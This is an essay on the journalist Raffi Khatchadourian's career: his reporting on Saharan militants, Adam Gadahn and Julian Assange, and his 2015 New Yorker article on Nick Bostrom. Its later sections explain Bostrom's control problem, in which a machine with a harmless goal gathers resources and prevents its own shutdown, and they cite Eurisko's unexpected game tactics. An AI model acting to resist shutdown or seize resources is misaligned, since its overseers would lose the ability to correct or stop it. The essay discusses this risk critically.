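# Raffi Khatchadourian: his career at The New Yorker and his reporting on technology and AI risk

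## Education, early reporting and first years at The New Yorker (to 2008)

Raffi Khatchadourian is an American journalist who has written for The New Yorker since 2007. General readers may know him for a 2010 profile of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. Readers interested in AI risk usually come across him through "The Doomsday Invention", his November 2015 article on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the dangers of machines far more capable than people.

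### Moscow, Central Asia and the pipeline

Khatchadourian earned a bachelor's degree at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, and a master's in international relations at Columbia University. He began his journalism career in Moscow at The Russia Journal, an English-language weekly, where he was chief copy editor and also wrote news stories and editorials.

After returning from Moscow, he freelanced for The Nation, the San Francisco Chronicle, The Baltimore Sun, Smithsonian and other publications. In 2001 he travelled through Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan for The Nation and the Chronicle, reporting on the American military involvement in Afghanistan.

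His most ambitious project of those years was a five-part series on an oil pipeline, which the New York weekly The Village Voice ran between February and April 2003. The Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan pipeline is named after Baku, on Azerbaijan's Caspian coast, Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, and Ceyhan, a Turkish port on the Mediterranean. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting put its planned length at 1,760 kilometres, more than 1,000 of them in Turkey, and its cost at 2.95 billion dollars. At its peak the pipeline would carry a million barrels a day, and the head of Azerbaijan's oil fund expected it to earn the country at least 700 million dollars a year.

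The route was a political choice. Oil & Gas Journal's *Political oil supply* (2003) explained that Washington backed the pipeline because it would bring Caspian oil to market without crossing Iran, Russia or Armenia. Khatchadourian reported on its construction through all three host countries. The headlines of the instalments are more about guns and resentment than oil engineering: "Crude Measures", "Code of the Kalashnikov", "Disgust, Distrust and Death Threats", "America Builds an Army for Industry" and "The Price of Progress".

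### Checking other people's facts

In 2003 he also joined The New Yorker as a fact-checker. A magazine's fact-checkers verify each statement in an article before publication, going through the draft line by line with the writer's notes, recordings and documents. Names, dates and distances are easy to check. The checker also telephones people who appear in the article, including those who will dislike it, to ask whether the facts about them are right. If a statement fails the check, the checker, writer and editor agree on a change. The checker's name does not appear on the article.

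Staff writers and freelance contributors at The New Yorker both publish under their own names. A staff writer has a continuing post and finds and reports stories over weeks or months, while a freelancer sells each piece separately. Khatchadourian worked at the magazine for about four years before he published an article of his own there, and during that time he reported for other outlets.

A fellowship from the International Reporting Project paid for some of this work. The project, run from the Johns Hopkins school of international studies in Washington, sent American journalists abroad to cover stories that the US press was neglecting. Its directory of 2005 fellows, in *Reporting Around The World*, lists sixteen names and gives Khatchadourian's affiliation as The New Yorker and his country as Algeria. Rediff's *Fellowship for Indian-American scribe* (2005) described the programme for the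 next group, in early 2006, as eight weeks of study in Washington followed by five weeks of reporting overseas, with each fellow working alone.

### A militant in the Sahara

The Algerian work led to a long two-part article about the American military in the Sahara. *War in the Greatest Desert* followed the hunt for Ammari Saifi, a former Algerian paratrooper who had become a commander in the Salafist Group for Preaching and Combat (GSPC), an Islamist insurgent organisation. In 2003 Saifi's men seized 32 European tourists in the Algerian desert. The kidnapping ended after 177 days with a ransom of five million euros, which by some estimates equalled a quarter of Niger's defence budget. Saifi spent the money on vehicles and weapons, and in early 2004 he was racing east towards Chad with about fifty fighters while American reconnaissance aircraft tracked him. The Village Voice, which had published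 the pipeline series, ran the same text as *Pursuing Terrorists in the Great Desert*.

Khatchadourian never spoke to Saifi, the article's central figure, and relied instead on people who had met him. Rainer Bracht, a German engineer and one of the hostages, described the overloaded pickups on the evening of the kidnapping, the men with Kalashnikovs, and a tall man in an orange headscarf who stood apart and gave few orders. Bracht noticed that Saifi insisted on using a translator although he spoke fluent French, which all the captives understood. Patrick Forestier, a French journalist who had interviewed Saifi, told Khatchadourian that Saifi once boasted of knowing the satellite telephone number of Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. The article also draws on the Algerian press, a North Africa correspondent, a scholar of jihadist movements in Paris, and a former CIA analyst of bin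 Laden.

Besides the chase, the article covers a dispute over how large the threat was and who got to decide. After the attacks of September 2001, State Department officials saw people and money with "links" to al-Qaeda moving into the Sahel, the belt of dry country south of the Sahara. They brought the US military's European Command, which was then responsible for much of Africa, a proposal to send American forces to the region. The two sides soon disagreed. In 2002 the military wanted to attack the camps of another Algerian, Mokhtar Belmokhtar, who it believed was arming radicals. The State Department thought the intelligence was inconclusive, and the embassy in Mali feared that bombing would create more radicals. The attack did not go ahead. Vicki Huddleston, the ambassador at the time, told Khatchadourian that Belmokhtar had been supporting a nomadic group, the Kunta Arabs, in fights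 with other desert tribes, and that they were "certainly not terrorists". A Pentagon official said the bombing plans had never been "serious options".

The Pan Sahel Initiative went ahead with a first-year budget of about 6.5 million dollars. Under it, American troops would train companies of 150 soldiers in Chad, Niger, Mali and Mauritania. The programme had looked preventive until the tourists disappeared. General Charles Wald, the deputy head of European Command and an architect of the policy, called the kidnapping a "blessing in disguise".

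Khatchadourian drew on that remark when he wrote, in his own voice, that Saifi had become the "central and most vivid justification" for a larger American presence in the region, so readers know that some of the people describing Saifi had a reason to exaggerate his importance. Yet he relied largely on such people, an unnamed American intelligence officer and an unnamed European diplomat, for evidence that the ransom had turned a small militia into a serious force. His own judgment that Saifi was "by far the most sophisticated" militant in the area goes further than any named witness does.

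Khatchadourian gave three possible motives for the kidnapping and did not choose among them. The captors told Bracht that they wanted money for weapons to fight the Algerian government. Michael Scheuer, a former CIA analyst, guessed that Saifi wanted to show that the GSPC was not beaten. Khatchadourian added that Saifi may have been following al-Qaeda's advice to attack tourism.

The opening describes the convoy in cinematic detail. Weapons rattle in their mountings, windshields cloud with grit, and the fighters lay out their prayer rugs in a row while the wind blows through their gowns. Khatchadourian was not in the convoy, and he names no witness for those moments. He writes that Saifi "might" stop for prayer if he believed there was time, which hints that the scene is partly a reconstruction. This kind of reconstruction is common in magazine writing and can rest on solid interviews, but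 a reader cannot tell which details somebody saw and which are a fair picture of how such convoys travel.

### "Azzam the American"

Khatchadourian's first article for The New Yorker, in the issue of January 22, 2007, was a profile of Adam Gadahn, an American who made propaganda for al-Qaeda. Profiles normally draw on time spent with the subject and interviews with others, but Khatchadourian never spoke to Gadahn. Journalists call this kind of profile a write-around.

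Gadahn grew up on a remote goat farm in Riverside County, California, where his parents taught him at home, according to the radio host Madeleine Brand (2015). As a teenager in the mid-1990s he moved in with his grandparents in Orange County, converted to Islam and became radical at a mosque in Garden Grove, before leaving for Pakistan. His first propaganda work, according to the Anti-Defamation League, was narrating a translated bin Laden speech in 2002. In October 2004 he appeared on video with his face covered, called himself "Azzam al-Amriki", or Azzam the American, and threatened attacks that would make the streets of America "run red with blood". In 2006 prosecutors charged him with treason, a charge no American had faced for more than fifty years, according to the Miller Center's *Azzam the American* (2007). Khatchadourian spoke about the case in March 2007 at the centre, a public-affairs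 institute at the University of Virginia.

Khatchadourian had no access to Gadahn, so he relied on Gadahn's writings and recordings, people who had known the family, and officials and terrorism specialists. These included Randy Parsons, who ran the FBI's counterterrorism work in Los Angeles from 2002 to 2006. Khatchadourian portrayed Gadahn as useful to al-Qaeda for his familiarity with American life, as its "translator, video producer and cultural interpreter".

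These sources are useful for different periods of Gadahn's life. He wrote an essay about his conversion at the time, before he had an organisation to speak for, and in it, as Kirkus Reviews quotes him, he found that Islam "fit my personal theology". The videos were scripted for an audience, so they are better evidence of what al-Qaeda wanted Americans to hear than of what he privately thought. Neither the essay nor the videos cover the years in between, when he became a militant, and for those a reporter depends on witnesses. Friends of the family can describe Gadahn and his parents, but they are poorly placed to know what went on inside a circle of radicals. An FBI official knows more about the circle, but as an investigator building a case.

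Khatchadourian turned to Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, for an explanation that went beyond this one unusual life. Sageman had gathered the available data on 172 jihadists for his book *Understanding Terror Networks*. Penn Press, summarising this part of the article in *Sageman's Deadly "Bunch of Guys"*, wrote that Sageman found poverty, past mental illness, a criminal record and brainwashing had little to do with their militancy. He instead emphasised friendship and kinship, through which small groups of young men, the "bunch of guys" of the title, drew each other in.

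Gadahn's history in Garden Grove fits this fairly well. The Counter Extremism Project's *Adam Gadahn*, which cites both Khatchadourian and the Los Angeles Times, describes his attachment to Diab, a follower of Omar Abdel-Rahman. Abdel-Rahman, the "blind sheikh," had lectured on violent jihad at the mosque in 1992. Gadahn and Diab began calling the mosque's leaders "infidels" for reaching out to other faiths. Gadahn also became involved with Diab's charity, which the US government closed after the September 2001 attacks for sending money to extremists.

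Still, one case that fits a theory is weak support for it. Many young men fall in with intense older friends and never hurt anybody, and a sample made up entirely of jihadists cannot show how jihadists differ from them. Sageman's numbers are most useful in the article as a check on the writer. A goat farm, home schooling and a lonely adolescence seem to suggest a psychological explanation, but a reporter who knows that such explanations failed across 172 cases has a reason to distrust it.

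It is hard to judge how accurate the portrait is, because Gadahn never stood trial and an American drone strike killed him in January 2015. Other writers have relied on it. In a review of Stalinsky's later book on Gadahn, Kirkus Reviews called the January 2007 New Yorker article "indispensable" to the early chapters. This reliance reflects well on the reporting, but it also means that later accounts of Gadahn's youth do not independently confirm Khatchadourian's.

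The profile was a finalist for a National Magazine Award, the main American prize for magazines, in the profile-writing category. On May 1, 2008, a National Public Radio programme featured him under the headline "'New Yorker' Writer Could Win With First Piece". By then he had published a second long article in the magazine, "Neptune's Navy" (November 2007), about Paul Watson, an anti-whaling campaigner who sends his own ships after whalers. The New Yorker made him a staff writer in 2008. EVN Report's *Raffi Khatchadourian*, a biography for a media festival in Armenia, also gives that date.

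## Reporting on war and secrecy, and the Julian Assange profiles (2009–2017)

As a staff writer, Khatchadourian often wrote about soldiers and state secrets. *The Kill Company* (July 2009) examined Operation Iron Triangle, an American assault in Iraq in May 2006 during which soldiers shot and killed eight Iraqi men. Colonel Michael Steele, who commanded the operation, had told his men to think of themselves as apex predators, though he also called them sheepdogs, bred to protect the defenceless. Khatchadourian drew on an Army general's investigation, the soldiers' hearings and interviews with officers to set out the conflicting accounts of how the men died. He found that several soldiers, including General Peter Chiarelli, believed Steele's aggressive training and his reading of the rules of engagement had made a massacre more likely. Chiarelli formally reprimanded Steele. Whether the speeches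 caused the killings is a matter of judgment, and Chiarelli was not neutral, since he favoured reconstruction and civil outreach over Steele's approach of hunting insurgents.

*Operation Delirium* (December 2012) describes how Army doctors at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland gave nerve agents, LSD and other drugs to nearly five thousand soldiers during the Cold War. James Ketchum, a psychiatrist who had run many of the tests and still defended them, sent Khatchadourian a digital copy of his private archive of tens of thousands of pages. Khatchadourian compared it with official studies and the memories of test subjects and of doctors who had objected at the time. He established that the Army did not tell the soldiers which drugs they were getting and did not track their health afterwards, but he could not determine how much lasting harm the tests did. A National Academy of Sciences study in 1985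 had failed to account for forty per cent of the subjects. Matthew Meselson (2012), a Harvard biologist who had disagreed with Ketchum over chemical weapons in 1969, wrote to the magazine that the article "deftly characterizes" Ketchum's career.

### A rented house in Reykjavik

"No Secrets" (June 2010), the profile of Julian Assange, came out between those two articles. Khatchadourian sat in the room while Assange worked, a method he used again for the Bostrom article. He had never met the subject of "Azzam the American."

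Khatchadourian did not explain how he had gained access to Assange until his second profile, *Man Without a Country* (August 2017), seven years after the first. In early 2010, Assange was moving around Europe with a large store of classified files and a growing fear of surveillance. He told Khatchadourian that he was trying to reach Iceland and suggested that Khatchadourian come at once. They met in Reykjavik a few days later, soon after dawn. That morning, a few hours after they met, Assange showed him a secret Army video and went through it with him moment by moment.

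The 2010 article does not mention that Assange had invited Khatchadourian just before launching a publicity campaign. It opens with Assange telling the owner of the house that he and his companions are journalists who have come to write about the volcano, and it describes what Khatchadourian saw in the house.

The video, which the group called Project B, ran for 38 minutes and came from the camera of an Apache helicopter over Baghdad in 2007. It shows American crews killing at least eighteen people, including two Reuters journalists. Reuters had spent three years asking the Army for the footage under the Freedom of Information Act. Assange wanted to show it to reporters in Washington on April 5, which left him less than a week. About half a dozen Icelandic activists and about as many foreign volunteers helped him. Rop Gonggrijp, a Dutch hacker and businessman, advanced about ten thousand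 euros, stocked the kitchen and tracked everyone's tasks on yellow notes stuck to the cabinets.

Khatchadourian's access was most useful in his account of how the film was edited. Assange considered calling it "Permission to Engage" before choosing "Collateral Murder." An activist complained that the soldiers' radio banter in the opening would let viewers bond with them, so the editor took their voices out. Assange and Gonggrijp replayed a blurry shot of a man in the street and could not decide whether he was carrying a rocket launcher.

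Assange also cut the last attack, in which three missiles destroyed a building, because he thought it would be too much for viewers. Then two Icelandic journalists he had sent to Baghdad found the building's owner, who said that families had been living there and that seven residents had died. Assange wanted to put the attack back in, but there was no time. The activists discussed withholding the news until the Army denied killing civilians, and then releasing it to contradict the denial.

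Khatchadourian's reading of the footage differed from Assange's. Assange called the second attack, on a van whose occupants were helping a wounded man, "clearly murder". Khatchadourian thought it questionable but arguable, because the law lets soldiers fire on combatants who are assisting the wounded, and the crew might reasonably have taken the men for combatants. He pointed out that the battalion on the ground had suffered more than 150 attacks and roadside bombings in the previous month. He found the missile strike, which the eighteen-minute film left out, the hardest to defend. He wrote that it may have been negligent homicide or worse, and asked why the Army had never investigated it. Assange showed footage of the strike separately in Washington, but much of the coverage was about the journalists and the camera that the crew had mistaken for a weapon.

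### How WikiLeaks handled submissions

WikiLeaks received about thirty submissions a day and usually posted the credible ones unedited, with commentary. Assange called this "scientific journalism". He thought journalists should supply their data so that others can check it, as biologists have to when they publish a paper on DNA. The New Yorker later did something similar when it published a companion set of primary sources for "Operation Delirium". Muckraker Farm's *Operation Delirium* (2012) lists these sources.

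Khatchadourian wrote that a document submitted to WikiLeaks went first to PRQ, a Swedish internet company that protects its clients' anonymity, then to a server in Belgium, and then to a country whose laws Assange considered helpful, where engineers removed it and stored it elsewhere. The whole route was encrypted and ran through a modified version of Tor, a network that hides who is sending data to whom. WikiLeaks computers also sent hundreds of thousands of fake submissions along the route to hide the real ones from eavesdroppers. Khatchadourian had spoken to Assange and to an engineer who would talk only by encrypted chat, but he quoted no outside expert who had examined the system.

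He also found that the site's first documents came from intercepted internet traffic rather than leakers. An activist who ran a server in the Tor network noticed hackers from China using it to collect foreign governments' information, and began recording the traffic. These recordings allowed Assange to say that WikiLeaks had "received over one million documents" before it launched. The first one it posted, in December 2006, was a Somali rebel leader's supposed order to hire criminals to kill government officials. WikiLeaks did not know whether the order was genuine, and asked in its own commentary whether American intelligence had forged it, but its authenticity was never determined.

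In the house, Khatchadourian asked Assange why he had posted soldiers' Social Security numbers. Assange said he could not weigh every detail and that the numbers might help somebody investigate wrongdoing. He had a policy of warning people named in certain documents, but he accepted that WikiLeaks's work might leave "blood on our hands". Steven Aftergood, who publishes sensitive government records himself, had declined to join the WikiLeaks board because he thought the organization did not consider such questions enough.

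### The hacker called Mendax

Assange got a modem in 1987, when he was sixteen. He called himself Mendax, from Horace's phrase for "nobly untruthful", and joined two other hackers in a group named the International Subversives. They broke into networks including those of the US Department of Defense and the Los Alamos National Laboratory. One night in September 1991, he was inside the Melbourne terminal of Nortel, a Canadian telecom company, when he noticed an administrator was logged on. Assange wrote to the administrator that he had taken control, then said he had done no damage and asked him not to call the federal police.

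The police came that October, and Assange faced 31 counts and up to ten years in prison. He pleaded guilty to 25, and the judge, who saw little in the case beyond "intelligent inquisitiveness", ordered him to pay a small sum in damages. During the same years, he and his mother were fighting for full custody of his son. They secretly taped meetings with child-protection officials. They also used an early form of the WikiLeaks model, handing out flyers that asked the agency's workers to send inside information to a "central databank", anonymously if they wished. One worker leaked them an internal manual.

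### The argument about consent

Near the end of the profile, Khatchadourian gave his own judgment of WikiLeaks. More than a hundred people and institutions had threatened the site with legal action, but almost none had sued, because removing its contents would have meant finding them on more than twenty servers around the world. He wrote that this makes WikiLeaks an instrument for good where the laws are unjust. But democratic governments, he argued, keep secrets largely because their citizens agree that they should, in order to protect legitimate policies, and fair lawsuits deter publishers from abusing their power. He thought a publisher beyond the control of any court has the unaccountable power that Assange said he hated, and he predicted that the problem would grow as WikiLeaks became a real institution.

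The problem with this argument is the word "agree", because citizens can consent to official secrecy in general but not to a particular secret they don't know about. They depend on courts, legislators and information laws to catch secrets that should never have been kept, and these safeguards failed with the helicopter video. Reuters tried to get it lawfully for three years and received nothing. Khatchadourian partly concedes this when he says the footage would probably never have become "Collateral Murder" if the Army had given it to Reuters. His argument is stronger against the release of soldiers' Social Security numbers, which exposed them to harm and revealed no official misconduct.

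### What readers made of it

On October 25, 2010, after WikiLeaks had released huge collections of military records from Afghanistan and Iraq, Columbia Journalism Review's *Times's Act Two Profile of Assange* called "No Secrets" "still the definitive read" on Assange and said it might always be. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, quoted the passage on democratic secrets and found a "worrying irony" in it. *Wikileaks, Secrets, and Hypocrisy*, a commentary from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, used Khatchadourian's "fascinating article" to begin a case against WikiLeaks. He had supplied plenty of material for a charge of hypocrisy by reporting that the people demanding openness from governments worked behind closed drapes, knew some of their own colleagues only by initials and misled their landlord about why they were there.

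Robert Manne, an Australian political writer, complained in 2011 that journalists had taken Assange's stories about his own life on trust. According to Manne, Assange had told the story of his childhood in two places, the New Yorker profile and *Underground*, a book about hackers by Suelette Dreyfus on which Assange had collaborated.

The complaint does apply to the profile, mainly in the pages on Assange's childhood. Khatchadourian's sources there are Assange and his mother, and he states in his own voice that the family had moved 37 times by the time Assange was fourteen. *Splendide Mendax*, in Open Letters Monthly, says that Assange "romanticized his life" and that he claimed to have lived in over fifty towns and attended 37 schools. Because the number 37 refers to moves in one account and schools in the other, it looks more like a family story than a count. The magazine's fact-checkers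 could ask mother and son whether the figure was right, but they would only hear the same story again.

Khatchadourian was cautious about Assange's claims. Assange told him that a cult with moles in the government had helped his mother's former partner pursue the family. Khatchadourian reported this as a suspicion and added that the mother often told friends where she was going, or hid in places where she had lived before. For the hacking case, he drew on the lead police investigator's account and the words of the prosecutor and judge. He witnessed the week in Reykjavik himself.

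### "Man Without a Country"

By 2017 it was publicly known that Chelsea Manning, an Army private, had leaked the helicopter video. She had also given WikiLeaks half a million military records and a quarter of a million diplomatic cables. Assange had been living in Ecuador's embassy in London since June 2012, when he sought refuge from extradition to Sweden, where prosecutors were investigating a rape allegation. Khatchadourian visited him several times and recorded many hours of interviews. Charles Crawford (2017), in *Assange and Oppression*, put the resulting profile at over 22,000 words and wrote that future readers would "struggle to find a better place to start".

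The main question was where WikiLeaks got the emails it published during the 2016 American election. Some belonged to the Democratic National Committee (DNC) and others to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. US intelligence agencies had concluded that Russian military intelligence stole both sets and passed them to WikiLeaks through a third party. Assange said his source was not the Russian government or any other state. He also hinted on television that the source might have been Seth Rich, a DNC employee murdered in Washington that July. When Khatchadourian asked him about this, Assange replied that he would never name a source.

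Khatchadourian checked the denial against the documents. On June 15, 2016, an online persona called Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone hacker, appeared and announced that WikiLeaks already had thousands of DNC files. WikiLeaks published none of them until July 22, but on July 6 the persona posted a batch of dull documents that were all attachments in the unreleased emails. Nearly half of the persona's first forty documents later turned up in Podesta's emails. A security firm with no ties to the Democrats traced the fake messages that had tricked Podesta and other Clinton staff to a single source. So much overlap would be hard to explain if the two leakers were unconnected.

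Khatchadourian's evidence about timing is more open to dispute. In early July Guccifer 2.0 told a journalist that WikiLeaks was "playing for time", when its staff were struggling to meet a deadline. Assange let slip to Khatchadourian that "we were given a little more time", and later insisted that the recording was faulty. Khatchadourian thought the July 6 documents looked like a threat from impatient Russian officers, but this is a guess about motive. A person close to WikiLeaks told him that in August Assange had urged the journalist Emma Best to turn down emails from Guccifer 2.0, and had hinted that he was in touch with the people behind that persona.

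None of this proves what Assange knew. Khatchadourian found it plausible that Assange didn't know where the DNC emails came from, but hard to believe that he didn't know the source of Podesta's, which came after a summer of public evidence against Russia. He thought the denials might do more harm than the emails did good, since the emails mostly confirmed what people already knew about the Democrats, while the denials helped hide an attack by one nuclear power on another. A system built to protect frightened individuals had turned out to suit an intelligence service just as well, a risk that doubts about the Somali order had already pointed to in 2006.

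Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, reported in 2019 that Russian military intelligence had carried out the hacks, run Guccifer 2.0 and transferred stolen files to WikiLeaks. He also found that Assange had falsely implied that Rich was the source. This confirmed Khatchadourian's main conclusion, but some of his details now look doubtful. He had inferred that Assange received DNC material by June 12. Mueller found that WikiLeaks wrote to Guccifer 2.0 on June 22 asking for new material, and that the Russians sent an encrypted file with access to the archive on July 14. If WikiLeaks did not have the emails on July 6, the documents posted that day are unlikely to have been a warning to hurry up. Intelligence officials had also told Khatchadourian of a go-between, but Mueller reported that WikiLeaks exchanged messages directly with Guccifer 2.0, though he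 could not rule out that visitors had carried some of the files by hand.

Although Khatchadourian criticised Assange, he had argued publicly against the Justice Department's investigation of the Manning leaks, and he repeated in 2017 that Assange's work on them, done well or badly, was not a crime. A former department official told him that prosecutors could not find a way to charge Assange for publishing secrets that would not also apply to the New York Times. The Trump administration charged Assange anyway. According to CJR, the Times opposed the charges in an editorial, though it was otherwise hostile to him. In June 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information, and he went home to Australia after a judge sentenced him to time served.

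## From science features to "The Doomsday Invention" (2009–2015)

Khatchadourian wrote long features about science and industry between his articles on soldiers and state secrets. "The Taste Makers" (November 2009) was about the people who invent flavours for bottled drinks. According to *Hocus-pocus* (2009), a post on the wine blog Dr. Vino, he followed a scientist at the flavour company Givaudan and her team as they smelled and tasted exotic fruits and recorded the molecules in the aromas. Longform, a website that collected magazine journalism, lists his features on BP's oil spill (2011) and on a surgical innovation that gave a man a new face (2012).

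"A Star in a Bottle" (March 2014) was about ITER, an experimental reactor that an international partnership was building in southern France. Its designers hoped to get energy by fusing hydrogen nuclei, as the sun does, inside a super-hot cloud held in place by magnets. The American contribution included a 1,000-ton magnet, which had to travel to a Texas port around midnight on a truck two lanes wide. A reviewer for Knight Science Journalism, a programme at MIT, wrote that Khatchadourian "does not do a lot of science" but thought the article wonderful. Khatchadourian never predicted failure, but his account of the shortage of money, the tangled lines of authority and the thin margins for error left the reviewer expecting something to go badly wrong. The reviewer also noticed that the article left out the National Ignition Facility, a Californian laboratory trying to achieve fusion with lasers.

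In 2015 he turned to computing. "We Know How You Feel" (January) was about Affectiva, a company that Rana el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard founded in 2009 to make software that reads emotions. As Physics Today's *Computers learning to read human facial expressions* (2015) explains, such programs track moving points on the face, such as the corners of the lips, relative to fixed ones, such as the nose. They build on the psychologist Paul Ekman's system for classifying facial movements. According to Kift's *Metadata, and How You Feel* (2015), Affectiva's software also looks for changes in skin texture, such as wrinkles around an eye.

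"World Without End" (May) described the making of No Man's Sky, a video game that generates its planets from mathematical rules. To save computing power, the game draws only what the player can see. Sean Murray, its lead developer, said a planet "sort of" did not exist until somebody visited it, a remark the physicist Gleiser (2015) cited in a column. The developers called the article a "super detailed account of how we work" in *No Man's Sky in The New Yorker* (2015).

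By then Khatchadourian was reporting on Bostrom. He did not explain in the resulting article why he took up AI risk. The New York radio station WNYC interviewed him about flavours and fusion but lists no conversation about AI, so readers can only guess at his motive.

### The institute in Oxford

"The Doomsday Invention" (2015) has three parts. "Omens" introduces Bostrom and his ideas about extinction, "The Machines" covers the history of AI and the argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and "Mission Control" moves from his office to a scientific meeting in London. Khatchadourian interviewed Bostrom, his colleagues, an old friend of his from graduate school, and AI researchers who disagreed about him.

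Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group he had founded in 2005. He had come to the subject through transhumanism, a movement to overcome disease, ageing and even death with technology. In 1996 he joined an online discussion group of Extropians, libertarian transhumanists who wanted to build superintelligent machines and colonise space. Khatchadourian noticed a band around his ankle with contact details for Alcor, an Arizona company that Bostrom pays to freeze his body after death in case somebody can one day revive him.

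At the institute, Khatchadourian waited between two meeting rooms named after Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers who had helped to prevent nuclear wars. Bostrom arrived at two in the afternoon and took him shopping for the vegetables Bostrom drank for lunch. Bostrom was reluctant to let a reporter watch the staff at work, and hinted that some information was itself hazardous. He eventually allowed Khatchadourian into one session, where he laid out a problem on a whiteboard "with visible pleasure". About half a dozen people discussed whether a famine across a continent could set off political events that ended in human extinction. If it could, a disaster that was terrible but not itself existential might deserve as much attention as an existential one.

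Khatchadourian had much less access to Bostrom than he had to Assange's group in Reykjavik, where he watched them edit a film. He had to learn how Bostrom reasons mainly from interviews and published work, so the article is more about arguments than events.

### Explosions, owls and genies

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect far beyond human ability in nearly every field. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic account of how one might arise. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, could build a better one, which could build a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to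 keep it under control".

Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the change could also be sudden without any machine redesigning itself. Researchers might work for decades to match the intelligence of a mouse, then a chimp, then a village idiot. He said the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so the step from one to the other might be small, and nobody would have been alarmed until then.

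Khatchadourian set out several doubts about an intelligence explosion. Nobody knew whether intelligence could keep rising, whether a machine could avoid having to learn slowly from experience, or whether software could rewrite itself without breaking down. He added in his own voice that no programmer had yet written code that could substantially improve itself.

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 to mean a risk of extinction or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Khatchadourian describes three futures as seen from Bostrom's office: people become something greater, they perish or never recover, or they go on living much as they do now. Bostrom considers the third a catastrophe too, though this description makes it sound like a safe middle course. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists "permanent stagnation", in which humanity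 survives but never develops its technology fully, as one of four classes of existential catastrophe. A reader of the article could easily miss how much Bostrom worries about losing a splendid future, as well as about people dying.

The control problem is how to make a superintelligent machine do what people want. Bostrom introduces it in his book with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl egg, hoping to raise a protector, and put off learning how to tame owls until they have found one. His argument starts from a machine with a harmless goal, such as winning a game. The machine is more likely to reach any goal if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so it may try to gain resources and prevent a shutdown, without malice or regard for people. Bostrom compared the danger to fairy tales in which a genie grants a carelessly worded wish. He was not sure that a machine limited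 to answering yes or no would be safer, because working out an answer might involve taking actions in the world.

Khatchadourian's real-life example is Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game over ten thousand matches. It won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. The organisers changed the rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko is good evidence that a program can find tactics its human opponents would not have considered. But it stayed within the rules and did not try to gather resources or avoid being switched off, so the more worrying part of Bostrom's argument had to rest on reasoning alone.

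### A sum with a missing number

Bostrom argues that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability is enormously valuable. Khatchadourian illustrates this with a future of "trillions of digital minds thriving across the cosmos". He writes that if this future has a one per cent chance of happening, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives today.

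The sum multiplies three things: the chance of the good future, the cut in the risk, and the number of lives at stake. One per cent is 10⁻². A billionth of a billionth of one per cent is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The claimed result, a hundred billion times a billion, is 10²⁰ lives. To get there, the number of future lives has to be

10²⁰ ÷ (10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰) = 10⁴².

A trillion is only 10¹², so with a trillion minds the same calculation gives 10⁻¹⁰, or one ten-billionth of a life. A few trillion more would barely change the result, so the example as printed makes the effort look worthless.

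The population figure missing from Khatchadourian's article is in Bostrom's 2013 paper, where he estimates that computers spread through the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Bostrom gives this estimate a one per cent chance of being correct, but Khatchadourian presents the one per cent as the chance that the good future will happen. Bostrom also makes an arithmetic error that understates his case. His figures give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times the 10²⁰ he states. Khatchadourian repeats the incorrect result.

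The paper has a more modest example that works. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸, or 100 million, lives. The example doesn't assume digital minds or space travel, and a magazine reader could check the arithmetic.

The argument is open to dispute even if the numbers are right. Bostrom assumes that a possible life in the distant future counts as much as one today, and that the value of lives adds up, which many people reject. It is also hard to see how anyone could know that a project had cut the risk by 10⁻²⁰ rather than raised it. Bostrom says that saving a billion lives might raise or lower the total risk, and research meant to reduce the risk could also raise it. Khatchadourian sums up Bostrom's view as a belief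 that his work "could dwarf the moral importance of anything else". Bostrom is more cautious in the paper, where he offers the priority on existential risk as a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral ends.

### Khatchadourian's opinion of the book

Khatchadourian was impressed by *Superintelligence* but had reservations. He found it often lucid, with "moments of messianic urgency", and thought its contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy set of existing ideas. He sensed that Bostrom was building an argument he was afraid to state openly. He called some passages "so extravagantly speculative that it is hard to take them seriously", and wrote that Bostrom often gave machines nearly divine abilities.

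These are his own verdicts, but the article's praise for the book comes from others. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it.

His example of extravagant speculation is a poor one. He quotes Bostrom asking what would follow if we knew that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455. In the book, Bostrom uses this absurd number to argue that we could infer very little from an IQ score about what a machine could do. There were better examples, such as the machines that work out the nature of the universe and of human society by inspecting their own code.

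### Is it too early to worry?

Many AI researchers thought Bostrom's concerns were implausible or a distraction. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had dismissed the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex". But in the interview he agreed that the field would one day face deep philosophical questions, and said much of the disagreement was about time scale. He thought no responsible person expected anything like real AI within five to ten years. He would not rule out being wrong, but as a scientist he wanted to see evidence.

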